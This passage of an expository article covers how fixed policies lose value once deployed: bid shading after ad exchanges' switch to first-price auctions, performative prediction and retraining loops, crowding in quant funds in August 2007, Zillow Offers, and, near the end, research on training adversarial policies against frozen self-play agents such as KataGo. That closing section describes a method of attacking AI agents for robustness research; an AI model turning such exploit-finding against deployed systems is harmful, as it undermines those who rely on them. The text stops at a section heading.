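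AppNexus, Index Exchange and OpenX began introducing first-price auctions in 2017. Google announced in March 2019 that its exchange would follow. In Google's public explanation, *Simplifying programmatic*, Cox (2019) argued that a single advertisement could pass through several auctions with different rules, which made it hard for advertisers to value the space. Google (2019) records in its release notes that it made the change in October, kept at most 3 per cent of traffic on second price for comparison, and switched that traffic too by mid-December.

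### What the new rule demands of a bidder

In a second-price auction, a bidder's bid determines whether it wins but not the price it pays. Suppose a slot is worth 10 to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is 7, every bid above 7 wins and makes a profit of 3. If the highest rival bid is 12, winning would lose 2. A bid of 10 wins exactly when winning is profitable, so the bidder doesn't need to know anything about its rivals.

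Under first price that bid would earn nothing, so the bidder has to offer less than the slot is worth, a practice known as bid shading. A lower bid leaves more profit after a win but wins less often. Achddou, Cappé and Garivier (2021), in *Fast Rate Learning in Stochastic First Price Bidding*, write the expected profit from a bid $b$ on a slot worth $v$ as

$$U(b) = (v - b)\,F(b)$$

where $F(b)$ is the probability that no rival bids more than $b$. The best bid now depends on $F$, which a second-price bidder never had to learn.

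Cutting every bid by the same percentage may not work either. Suppose the highest rival bid is equally likely to be 2 or 6, and our bidder wins ties. If the slot is worth 9, the best bid is 2, for an expected profit of 3.5. If it is worth 11, the best bid triples to 6, for a profit of 5.

Learning $F$ is harder when exchanges reveal little. If an exchange announces only the winning bid, the winner does not learn how much less it could have bid and still won. Han and colleagues prove that a bidder in this case can still keep its regret over $T$ auctions to roughly $\sqrt{T}$. If bidders learn only whether they won, the worst-case regret grows at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$. Over a million auctions, ignoring constants and slower-growing factors, these rates give regrets of 1,000 and 10,000. Google's exchange gives bidders more information than this, as Bigler promised in *An update on first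 price auctions for Google Ad Manager* (2019).

### Two bidders, before and after

Two bidders compete for a slot that each values at an amount drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In a second-price auction, both bid their values and the winner pays the lower one, which averages 1/3. The winner's value averages 2/3, so the average profit is 1/3 per auction, or 1/6 for each bidder. If the auction switches to first price and neither bidder adapts, the winner pays their full value, 2/3 on average, and all the profit goes to the seller.

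If only A adapts, B still bids its value, so a bid of $b$ wins with probability $b$ and A's expected profit is $(v-b)\,b$. This is greatest at $b = v/2$, where it equals $v^2/4$, or 1/12 on average over all values of $v$. A now wins only a quarter of the auctions, down from half. If B also bids half its value, a bid of $b$ wins with probability $2b$ (up to a bid of 1/2). A's best bid is still $v/2$, but its expected profit rises to $v^2/2$, which averages 1/6. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, so the average price is half that, or 1/3 again.

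| Situation | Expected price | A's profit | A's regret | B's profit | B's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second price, both bid their value | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| First price, neither adapts | 2/3 | 0 | 1/12 | 0 | 1/12 |
| First price, only A adapts | 13/24 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| First price, both adapt | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

B earns nothing whether or not A adapts, but A's adaptation doubles B's regret because B's best possible profit is higher against a rival that shades its bids. When only A adapts, it has no regret but earns half of what it earned before the switch.

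When both bidders have adapted, they are in equilibrium: neither can gain by changing only its own policy. The seller then earns the same revenue as under second price. The revenue equivalence theorem extends this result to any number of bidders if they draw their values independently from the same distribution and maximize profit.

How much bidders shade their bids depends on how many are competing. With $N$ bidders of this kind, the equilibrium bid is $(N-1)/N$ of the value, so five bidders would each bid 80 per cent. If none of the five adapted, the average price would rise by 25 per cent, from 2/3 to 5/6. With two bidders, it would double. One therefore can't infer how many bidders have failed to adapt from the size of a price jump without knowing how many are competing.

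### Four switches on one exchange

Goke and colleagues looked for such a jump in records from Xandr, the exchange formerly called AppNexus. The records list how many impressions each bidder bought from each publisher each day and what it paid for them. They cover hundreds of millions of auctions a day but contain no losing bids. Groups of publishers switched to first-price auctions on four dates, and for each group the researchers compared the price change with the change among publishers that had not switched. This difference-in-differences method isolates the effect of the new rule if the two groups' prices would otherwise have moved in parallel.

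In some cases prices had not moved in parallel even before the switch, so the researchers also used a synthetic variant of the method, which gives more weight to the comparison publishers and earlier weeks that best match the switching group. In the table, the raw change compares the 30 days before the switch with the 30 days after. The standard estimate is for the first day after the switch, and the synthetic estimate is for the first week.

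| Date of switch | Publishers switching | Raw price change | Jump, standard method | Jump, synthetic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 160 | +39% | 73% | 43% |
| September 2019 | 44 | +21% | 34% | 25% |
| April 2020 | 15 | +21% | 41% | 25% |
| June 2020 | 1 | +80% | 63% | none detectable |

The revised study reports price increases of 25 to 70 per cent. If every bidder had moved to its equilibrium bid at once, prices would have settled immediately and, if revenue equivalence held, near the old level. In the 2017 group, prices stayed high for the 60 days that the standard method covers, and the synthetic method shows no lasting return to the old level before the comparison publishers switched too. In the September 2019 group, the increase had gone, or nearly gone, after about ten weeks, although prices rose again later in some versions of the analysis, for which the researchers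 have no clear explanation. In the April 2020 group, the standard method shows the increase fading within about 30 days and then returning for a time, while the synthetic method shows it taking about 15 weeks to disappear or nearly disappear.

Publishers told the demand-side platforms about the change in advance, and every bid request included a label for the auction type. Software with no input for the price rule, like the pacing agent that Safin and colleagues trained, could not have used that label unless someone redesigned the software.

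Fixed budgets can't explain the whole increase in the average price. They could contribute to it, since a bidder that spends the same amount on fewer impressions pays more for each one, but the number of impressions sold fell only in the September 2019 group, and total spending fell there too. The standard analysis showed no price jumps when repeated with false dates one year before the real ones.

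The June 2020 switch is weak evidence that bidders had learned from earlier switches, because the result rests on a single publisher. With the synthetic method, the estimated price effect for that publisher peaked at 68 per cent in the eighth week, but the margin of error included zero. Bidders may have been ready for the switch, or they may have been unprepared and the data too noisy to show it.

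A bidder's choice of software seems to have mattered more clearly than its size. In the 2017 switch, the price paid by advertisers using Xandr's own algorithm jumped by 39 per cent, and the increase was no longer detectable after six days. For everyone else, the price jumped by 84 per cent and stayed high for 60 days. Xandr had coordinated the switch, so its engineers were well placed to prepare. Xandr's users also had the smaller increase in September 2019 and June 2020, but in April 2020 their prices rose by 68 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for other bidders. They were also buying 80 per cent fewer impressions from the publishers that switched then, and Goke and colleagues suspect that they shaded their bids more heavily and so won only the slots they valued most. Bidder size was a poor predictor of the increase, since in 2017 prices rose most for small bidders and least for medium-sized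 ones.

### Eleven advertisements, bid by bid

A falling average price could mean that bidders learned to shade their bids, or that the worst overbidders moved their spending elsewhere. Distinguishing the two requires data on individual bids. *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions* (Alcobendas and Zeithammer, 2023) uses 19 million bids from a platform that changed its auction rules in early 2019. The data cover 11 advertisements that four large demand-side platforms placed on one publisher's website, from a month before the change to three months after it.

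Under second price, each bid showed what the impression was worth to the bidder. After the switch to first price, the researchers had to infer that value from the bid and the competition. Suppose a bidder offers 50 cents and wins 30 per cent of the time, but would win 25 per cent of the time at 40 cents. If the impression is worth $x$ cents, the expected profit is $0.30(x - 50)$ from the higher bid and $0.25(x - 40)$ from the lower one, so the higher bid is better only if $x$ is above 100. If the bidder offered 70 cents for the same kind of impression under second price, the impression is worth about 70 cents to it, and its 50-cent bid is too high.

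In general, let $G(b)$ be the probability of winning with a bid $b$. A bidder that prefers $b$ to a bid lower by $s$ must have a value of at least

$$x > b + s\,\frac{G(b-s)}{G(b) - G(b-s)}$$

Alcobendas and Zeithammer used the largest such bound from all the lower bids they could test. They estimated $G$ from auctions at most a few hours apart in which the same bidder made similar bids for the same advertisement. Matching auctions this way matters because an impression that attracts a high bid from one bidder tends to attract high bids from others. The method doesn't assume that rivals are in equilibrium, so it can be used while a market is still adjusting.

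After the switch, bids fell by about 5 per cent on average, while the cost per impression rose by about 35 per cent. The inferred minimum values averaged roughly 30 per cent above the values before the switch and showed no downward trend over the three months. Bidders shaded their bids (bid below their value) too little for 8 of the 11 advertisements. A stricter test compared the inferred minimum values with the highest weekly average bid from before the switch, in case the ordinary average was too low. For five advertisements, the minimum values still stayed at least 10 per cent above that bid throughout.

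Yet prices across the publisher's whole website were back to normal after about five weeks, and these long-running advertisements can't have caused that recovery. Perhaps the platforms shaded their bids properly only for new advertisements, or other bidders shaded too much or left. Alcobendas and Zeithammer chose advertisements with heavy bidding in every week, which allows a clean comparison over time but doesn't represent the market well. It may also be that nobody was closely monitoring campaigns that had run for months.

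Unlike Goke and colleagues, they found no consistently sophisticated bidder. In the month after the switch, one platform cut its average bid by 43 per cent for one advertisement and raised it by 24 per cent for another. But they left out a large bidder with corporate ties to the exchange. Bidders of that kind adapted fastest on Xandr in 2017, so the two studies may not conflict.

Slow adaptation also makes short experiments misleading. Google tested first-price auctions on a tenth of its inventory for months before switching fully. Digiday's *Publishers enjoy short-term CPM spikes up to 50% in first few days* reports that some publishers' CPMs (cost per thousand impressions) rose by 9 to 50 per cent within days of the full switch. Alcobendas and Zeithammer warn that a test that ends before bidders have adjusted will greatly overestimate long-run revenue from first-price auctions. A test on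 a small part of the market may be even more misleading, because a bidder that overpays on only a tenth of its purchases has less reason to rebuild its software.

### When bidders maximize return on investment

So far a bidder's success has meant profit, the value of a slot minus its price. But many demand-side platforms spend a campaign budget from an advertiser who does not expect any of it back and judges them by return on investment, which is profit divided by price. A slot worth 10 has a return of 1 if it costs 5 and a return of 4 if it costs 2.

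Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2026), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, worked out what such bidders do in equilibrium. Under second price they still bid their true value, because the bid doesn't affect the price. Under first price they maximize $F(b)\,(v-b)/b$. Dividing by the bid makes expensive wins less attractive, so they shade more than profit-maximizers do. For two bidders with values uniform between 0 and 1 and a minimum price $r$, the equilibrium bid is

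$$b(v) = \frac{v}{1 + \ln(v/r)}$$

With a minimum price of 0.05, their formulas give these results:

| Number of bidders | Bid on a slot worth 1, maximizing profit | Bid on a slot worth 1, maximizing return | Revenue under second price | Revenue under first price, bidders maximizing return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The switch to a first-price auction eventually costs the seller 45 per cent of its revenue with two bidders and 6 per cent with five. The seller still loses revenue, but less, when one of two bidders maximizes return and the other maximizes profit. Revenue also falls when bidders' values follow a bell curve, a case that required computing the equilibrium numerically.

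Real bidders don't know the formula, so Bichler and colleagues tested whether learning programs would reach the same bids. Three programs that maximized return on investment competed in 10 million auctions, each learning only from its own results. The researchers tried three standard trial-and-error methods, which differ in how they choose when to experiment, and also had programs using different methods compete against one another. In first-price auctions, the bids moved towards the equilibrium and revenue ended up close to the predicted level.

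In the simulated market, values came from the same distribution and the price rule stayed fixed for the whole run. The simulation also gave the programs the value of each impression, which a real platform has to estimate, and didn't require them to spread a budget over the day. The result shows that simple learners can find good first-price bids from scratch, but not how fast a policy trained under second price would recover after a switch. A real campaign may also end long before it has entered 10 million comparable auctions.

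### Failed adaptation, successful adaptation or collusion?

If an exchange's revenue jumps after a switch to first-price auctions and then declines, the decline may mean that bidders are adapting well, as in the two-bidder example. When bidders fail to adapt, the seller's revenue stays high at the advertisers' expense.

A fall in revenue below the old second-price level is harder to interpret. Some exchanges reported losing revenue after they switched, and one suspected cause is algorithmic collusion, in which learning programs settle on bids below the competitive level without any agreement. But bidders that maximize return on investment would also push revenue below the old level, even with each acting only for itself. Bichler and colleagues say low revenue is therefore not enough to prove collusion, but stress that this doesn't make collusion unlikely in real markets.

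Bids can mislead an investigator who assumes the wrong objective. In the model with two bidders that maximize return on investment and a minimum price of 0.05, a bidder who values the slot at 0.5 bids about 0.15 and wins half the time. A bid of 0.25 would win every time and raise its expected profit from 0.17 to 0.25, so an investigator who assumes that bidders want profit would see a bidder holding back for no good reason. But the higher bid would lower its expected return on investment from 1.15 to 1.00, so the lower bid is better for the bidder's actual objective. The number of bidders can also help an investigator identify the objective, since in this model the loss of revenue shrinks quickly as more bidders take part. A large and lasting loss in crowded auctions would be difficult to explain by return on investment alone.

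The same uncertainty about objectives affects the evidence of overbidding. If the platforms that Alcobendas and Zeithammer studied were maximizing return on investment, they should have shaded their bids even more than profit-maximizers, and their mistake was larger than the estimates suggest. But a platform may also gain from spending as much of its client's budget as possible, so bids that were too high for the advertiser may have suited the platform. The platforms in the study did win more than twice as many impressions, on average, in each of the first two months after the switch as in the month before it.

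## How can a policy change the conditions it was trained on?

The advertising exchanges changed their rules deliberately, but a policy can also lose money when no one changes any rule, because people respond to the policy itself. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated from past data can disappear once a government tries to exploit it, an argument now known as the Lucas critique. In old data, for example, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that permanently higher inflation would permanently lower unemployment. But firms would come to expect the higher inflation and take it into account when hiring, and the relationship would disappear. Ragnar Frisch had made the same argument in 1938. Lucas used it to criticize the large statistical models that governments were using to compare policies.

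Economists who accept the critique try to model what people want and what constrains them, since a new policy leaves those unchanged. Machine learning researchers have mostly treated the response instead as an unknown function from the deployed model to the data it will then receive. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set out this approach in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For instance, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

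### A shop that keeps retraining

Suppose a shop sells $a - p$ units a week at a price of $p$ dollars, where $a$ measures customers' interest. The seller knows that, for a given $a$, each extra dollar reduces weekly sales by one unit. The seller doesn't know that $a$ also depends on the price. Customers who expect high prices stop coming, so $a$ is $12 - p$ when the price is $p$.

The seller's records come from a giveaway, when $a$ was 12. If $a$ stayed at 12, revenue would be $p(12-p)$, which is highest at a price of 6. The seller charges 6 dollars and expects 36 dollars in revenue, but interest $a$ drops to 6 and nobody buys. Each week after that, the seller calculates the new $a$ from the latest sales and charges half of it, which would be the best price if $a$ didn't change again.

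| Week | Price | Revenue expected | Interest after customers respond | Revenue earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 20.25 | 7.50 | 13.50 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 14.06 | 8.25 | 16.88 |
| Eventually | 4 | 16 | 8 | 16 |

When the response is included, revenue is $p(12 - 2p)$, which is highest at a price of 3 dollars. The seller reached this price in week 2 but abandoned it because, with $a$ at 9, a price of 4.50 dollars appeared to yield 20.25 dollars in revenue.

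Let $M(\pi)$ be the environment that results from deploying policy $\pi$, and $V_{M}(\pi')$ the value of policy $\pi'$ in environment $M$. A policy is performatively stable if it is the best policy for the environment it produces, and performatively optimal if it earns the most when each policy is judged in its own environment:

$$\pi_S \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V_{M(\pi_S)}(\pi'), \qquad \pi_O \in \arg\max_{\pi} V_{M(\pi)}(\pi)$$

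The stable price is 4, but the optimal price is 3. Ordinary regret, measured in the current environment, is zero at 4 and 2.25 at 3, so an operator who minimizes it will move away from the better price.

### When retraining settles

If customers react more or less strongly, so that $a$ falls to $12 - kp$, the stable price is $p_S = 12/(2+k)$, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance from it by $k/2$:

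$$p_{t+1} - p_S = -\frac{k}{2}\,(p_t - p_S)$$

The distance halves every week at $k = 1$ but grows by half every week at $k = 3$. The stable price is then 2.40, but a price that starts at 2.50 moves to 2.25, then 2.63, then 2.06, in ever wider swings. Eventually it alternates between 0, when the shop gives its goods away, and 6, when nobody buys. A steady price of 1.50 would have earned 9 dollars a week.

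Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this threshold. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is how far the data shift per unit of change in the model, $m$ is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ is how much the slope of the loss changes per unit of change in the data. They define $\beta$ a little more broadly, but the proof needs only this part. In the shop $\varepsilon = k$, $m = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, so the condition is $k < 2$. They also construct cases in which only one of the conditions fails and retraining never settles.

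Abrupt responses to a forecast are particularly troublesome because there may be no stable forecast for retraining to reach. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Institutions create such jumps whenever they act on a cutoff. The paper cites public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, so the actual chance of graduating jumps at that threshold.

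Their solution is to choose at random among several models. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produces. To get a stable mixture, they run any no-regret learner, meaning one whose average regret against the best fixed model shrinks towards zero, and then pick at random from all the models it has deployed. Low regret means that no single model would have done much better on the data the deployed models produced, so the proof needs no assumption about how people respond.

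If the seller in the shop with $k = 3$ retrains on the average of all past weeks instead of the latest one, the price goes from 2.50 to 2.25, 2.44 and 2.41, and settles at 2.40. Old data did harm when the change came from outside, but here they keep the seller from overreacting to the shop's own last price change. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows that, under conditions like those of Perdomo and colleagues, a stable mixture can be converted into a single stable model.

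But a stable price of $2.40 earns only $5.76 of the possible $9. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between stable and optimal models, and the bound shrinks as the response weakens. For the original shop the bound is 6, which is uninformative because prices there only range from 0 to 6.

### Aiming at the best price

To find the optimal price, the seller has to include the customers' response in the calculation. The effect of a small price rise on revenue has two parts:

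$$\frac{d}{dp}\,\bigl[p\,(a(p) - p)\bigr] = \bigl(a - 2p\bigr) + p\,a'(p)$$

Retraining uses only the bracket on the right-hand side and ignores $p\,a'(p)$, the revenue lost because a higher price reduces customers' interest. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, estimate this term by comparing past deployments. In the original shop, prices of 6 and 3 led to interest of 6 and 9, so $a'$ is −1. At a price of 3, the bracket is 3 and $p\,a'(p)$ is −3, so they cancel and the seller keeps that price.

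Real data are noisy, so two weeks of data wouldn't be enough. The method also assumes that the seller knows the general shape of the data's distribution, such as a bell curve whose centre moves with the price. If revenue has several peaks, the search can get stuck on a lower one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) identifies conditions that rule this out, and shows that a well-behaved loss isn't enough.

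A stable price can also be unsuitable for reasons other than revenue. *Demand Response Under Stochastic, Price-Dependent User Behavior* (2026) considers prices meant to shift electricity use. In this setting, an algorithm that seeks a stable price updates it without checking whether the system is violating its operational constraint.

### Policies that act over many steps

The shop makes one decision a week, and its price affects only $a$. A policy that acts over many steps can also change which states it reaches. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the framework to this case, where both the rewards and the dynamics depend on the deployed policy.

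Even with a single state, stable and optimal policies can differ. In one example, an agent chooses action A with probability $\theta$ and action B otherwise. The rewards are $1/2 - \epsilon\theta$ for A and $1/2 + \epsilon\theta$ for B. A could be a free article, and B an advertisement that readers tolerate better when there are free articles around it. Always choosing B is stable and gives an average reward of $1/2$ per step. The optimal policy chooses A a quarter of the time and averages $1/2 + \epsilon/8$, but retraining would drop A because B has the higher reward under that policy.

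To make retraining converge, Mandal and colleagues subtract a penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions, so that the policy changes gradually when the environment does. The proof needs a penalty weight above

$$\frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\epsilon_r + 5S\epsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

where $S$ is the number of states, and $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_p$ measure how strongly rewards and dynamics respond. With ten states, $\gamma = 0.9$, fixed dynamics and $\epsilon_r = 0.01$, this is about 76,000. If there are two actions per state and rewards are at most 1, the penalty then exceeds 180,000 for every policy, while the whole return is at most 10. A policy trained that way would barely take the reward into account. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so retraining may well settle with a much smaller penalty, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

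Customers may also take time to respond. Suppose interest in the shop moves only halfway towards its new level each week. At a price of 6, the shop then earns 18 dollars in the first week, 9 in the second and 4.50 in the third, with earnings continuing to fall towards zero. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) studies gradual responses like this. One approach keeps each policy in place for several rounds before retraining, so that the data reflect more of the response. The paper introduces a variant that also uses data from the earlier rounds, which converged significantly faster in simulations.

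These methods all seek a stable policy, whereas *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents an algorithm for finding the optimal one. The algorithm changes the policy slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and measures each version's return in the environment that version produces. Repeating this comparison many times shows which change would raise the return. In the original shop, a seller at the stable price of 4 dollars would try 3.90 and 4.10, earn 16.38 and 15.58 dollars respectively, and so lower the price.

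The algorithm provably approaches the optimum if the environment responds smoothly, the agent keeps visiting every state, and a bonus for random behaviour is large enough relative to the environment's response. The optimum is measured with that bonus included. Halving the error takes about sixteen times as many evaluations. That may be practical in a simulator, where Chen and Huang got better results than with retraining, but in a market each evaluation means deploying a policy and waiting for people to respond.

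### Small improvements and complete changes of policy

Randomizing among policies gives weaker guarantees over many steps than it does for single predictions. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes local from global stability. A mixture of policies is locally stable if, roughly, no small adjustment would raise the return in the environments it produces. It is globally stable if no other policy, however different, would do better in those environments. A simple algorithm achieves local stability however the environment responds to the policy, even if it changes abruptly. The algorithm shifts probability towards higher-value actions, and does so faster in states it visits often.

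Global stability can be impossible. Mandal's counterexample works like a row of ten checkpoints, each with two doors. On some days the left doors are safe and the right doors fail one time in five, and on other days it is the reverse. The environment picks whichever arrangement is worse for the deployed policy. If the policies in the mixture choose almost evenly between doors, and the two kinds of day are equally common, the agent gets through all ten checkpoints about 35 per cent of the time. Changing the choice at one checkpoint helps on some days and hurts just as much on others. But always going left would succeed on every left-safe day and on 11 per cent of the other days, which is 55 per cent overall.

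If the dynamics can vary only within a distance $\epsilon_P$ of a fixed reference, a variant of the algorithm comes within about $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$ of global stability. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon_P = 0.01$, this bound is 9, while the highest possible value is 10. Mandal proves that some gap is unavoidable, but the proven minimum is far smaller than this bound, so how close an algorithm could get remains open.

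An operator usually only needs to know whether the next update will help. In the shop, the move from 3 to 4.50 looked like a gain of 2.25 dollars but turned out to be a loss of 4.50. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in simulations. In Leduc, a simplified form of poker, 2.5 per cent of the updates that looked like improvements did harm when the other player adapted for one step, and 51.7 per cent did when the other player adapted for eight.

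Testing every candidate update under realistic conditions takes a lot of resources, so Wang and colleagues run a limited number of tests where the results are most likely to change the choice. In a driving simulator with eight candidates, the average loss from choosing the wrong update was 0.0055 with this method and 0.0435 when the tests were spread evenly. The method also helped considerably in Leduc poker, but only slightly in Kuhn poker, an even simpler game. The main comparison in Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent simulations, was inconclusive.

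### Crowded trades and August 2007

In financial markets, a trader's own orders move prices, an effect called price impact. Buying pushes the price up, so the buyer pays more and keeps less of the expected profit. A test on recorded prices leaves out this effect unless someone adds an estimate of it.

Crowding makes the problem worse. Suppose a strategy earns 0.6 per cent on a very small trade, and the return falls in proportion to the total amount traded. A single trader who chooses the most profitable size earns a return of 0.3 per cent. With two traders, each choosing the best size given what the other does, the return is 0.2 per cent, and with five it is 0.1 per cent, even though each of them could have seen 0.6 per cent in the same historical data.

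Crowding also creates a risk that may not appear in the historical data. In the week of 6 August 2007, many quantitative hedge funds, which trade by statistical rules, suffered record losses while the wider stock market showed little sign of trouble. Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, quote press reports that one Highbridge fund was down 18 per cent for the month by 8 August and that a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 per cent in a week. These funds used models to choose which stocks to buy and which to bet against, so that gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market would largely cancel out.

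Khandani and Lo propose that one or more large funds had to sell such a portfolio quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Selling the favoured stocks and buying back the others moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Borrowing then spread the losses, because a fund that has borrowed to buy stocks may have to sell some when prices fall. If a lender allows holdings of at most five times a fund's own money, a fund with 100 million dollars can hold 500 million in stocks. A 2 per cent fall in prices leaves it with 90 million of its own money and 490 million in stocks. Its limit is then 450 million, so it has to sell 40 million, which lowers prices further for everyone else.

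Because the funds' positions were secret, Khandani and Lo reconstructed events by simulating common strategies on actual prices and trades. Portfolios based on company valuations declined throughout July. A simulated strategy of buying recent losers and selling recent winners, a simple form of market-making, made money before and after the week of 6 August but lost money during it. Khandani and Lo inferred that funds were already selling in July, and that from 8 August the traders who normally absorb such orders also pulled back.

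Khandani and Lo stress that their evidence is indirect and ask readers to be sceptical. The rebound on 10 August 2007 supports their explanation, since prices depressed by forced selling should recover once the selling stops. It also suggests that retraining on that week's data would have been a mistake. The relationships the funds relied on hadn't necessarily disappeared, and a fund that sold at the bottom missed the recovery.

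### What happens after a strategy is published

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, looked for a slower form of crowding. They collected 97 characteristics, such as a company's size or its recent returns, that studies had found to predict stock returns. For each one, they simulated a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the lowest. They then compared the portfolios' returns over three periods: the years the original study covered, the years from then until publication, and the years after publication.

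The average portfolio earned 0.58 per cent a month in the original data. McLean and Pontiff estimate that its return was 26 per cent lower between the end of those data and publication, and 58 per cent lower after publication. A predictor found by luck should fail on new data even before it is published. Luck can therefore explain a decline of at most 26 per cent, and perhaps less, because some investors had probably read early drafts. McLean and Pontiff attribute at least the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the publication.

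Other results support their interpretation. After publication, trading volume rose in those stocks, and so did bets against the ones with low predicted returns. Returns fell less where trading was costly or risky, which should deter some investors from copying the strategy. The decline in returns also remained after they allowed for a general trend over time. As McLean told Fortune (2012) when an early version of the paper appeared, trading on a published strategy brings prices closer to fundamental values and so makes the strategy less profitable.

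McLean and Pontiff found that the returns shrank after publication but did not disappear, and both results were statistically significant. After publication, a portfolio's returns also became more closely correlated with those of other published predictors and less closely with those of predictors that were still unpublished. One explanation is that the same investors trade on many published predictors at once. If so, a fund that spreads its money over several published strategies has less protection against forced selling, like that of August 2007, than the older data would suggest.

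### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, an American property website, used its price estimates to buy homes directly from their owners and resell them, in a programme called Zillow Offers. In October 2021 it stopped signing new purchase contracts for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of renovations. In November it announced that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It also reduced the stated value of its homes by about 304 million dollars, because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for. Rich Barton, its chief executive, said that home prices were far less predictable than the company had expected.

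Many commentators offered another explanation, adverse selection, in which owners are more likely to accept an offer that exceeds what their home is worth. Suppose two homes look identical to the pricing software, but one is worth 280,000 dollars and the other 320,000. An offer of 300,000 for each is right on average. But if the owners know what their homes are worth, only the owner of the cheaper one will accept, and the buyer loses 20,000 dollars on every purchase. This problem would not appear in training data from ordinary sales, because it arises when the software's own offers determine which homes the company buys.

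The write-down fits either explanation. Adverse selection should have been present from the programme's first purchases, so it doesn't by itself explain why the large loss came in late 2021. But house prices had been rising fast, which could have prevented large losses earlier, because a company that pays too much can still resell at a profit in a rising market. It would help to compare the later sale prices of homes whose owners accepted Zillow's offers with those of similar homes whose owners refused, to separate selection from a forecasting error that affected all homes alike.

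## How do opponents find and use a fixed policy's weaknesses?

The customers who stayed away from the shop, and the owners who may have sold Zillow their worse homes, were only acting in their own interests. A rival can go further and study a policy to find situations it handles badly, then create those situations. This is easier when the policy no longer learns, because the rival can take its time and use the same weakness repeatedly.

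### What exploitability measures

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, an opponent who always plays paper averages 0.25, because they win half the rounds and lose a quarter. Always playing rock would average 0 and always playing scissors −0.25, so paper is the best response.

In equilibrium, both players choose each option a third of the time and average 0. Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent gains beyond its equilibrium payoff. If $u(\sigma, \pi)$ is the opponent's average payoff from playing $\sigma$ against the policy $\pi$, and $u^*$ is its payoff in equilibrium, then

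$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, \pi) - u^*$$

For the player who favours rock, this is $0.25 - 0 = 0.25$. An opponent who chooses at random would break even against that player, so a player can have a good record against ordinary opponents and still have this weakness.

A policy with zero exploitability doesn't always win the most. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each option a third of the time breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every round. Lantz makes the same point about poker in *go lives*, where a perfect player wins less than they could against a drunk tourist. But a player who departs from equilibrium to win more also becomes exploitable.

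A computer can calculate exploitability exactly in small games, but Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, which is too many for this. For large games, researchers train an attacker against the policy and measure how well it does. The result is a lower bound on exploitability, since a better attacker might do better.

### Why self-play leaves gaps

Many game-playing agents learn by self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself. This gives the agent an opponent of the right strength at every stage of training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) notes that idealized versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. But in a large game, real training stops long before the agent has fully explored the game, and the agent encounters only situations that arise from the copies' own choices.

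Suppose a position arises only after one player makes three unusual moves, each of which the policy would choose one time in a hundred. When the policy trains against a copy of itself, the copy will make all three moves about once in a million games, so the policy gets almost no practice at what comes next. An opponent who wants that position can make all three moves in every game.

Copies of a policy can also come to depend on each other's habits. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), a policy for a coin-collecting game earned a reward of 240 when it played with a copy of itself, but only 4.6 with an adversary trained to expose its weaknesses. One weakness was that the policy relied on both agents moving around each other clockwise. The adversary's training ruled out plain sabotage, such as collecting no coins, which would have reduced any policy's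 reward to zero.

### Training an attacker against a frozen victim

Researchers attack a policy by freezing its parameters and training a second agent against it. The frozen policy, called the victim, becomes part of the second agent's environment, so researchers can use standard reinforcement learning to search for a way to beat it.

In 2020 Gleave and colleagues used this approach on simulated humanoids, including wrestlers and goalkeepers, that had learned to compete through self-play. Wang and colleagues, who built on that work, say that attackers in such environments can often win just by causing small changes in the victim's movements. But the victims were worse than humans at these tasks, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with more skill. Researchers could check this in Go, where programs had become far stronger than any human.

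### Beating KataGo without playing Go well

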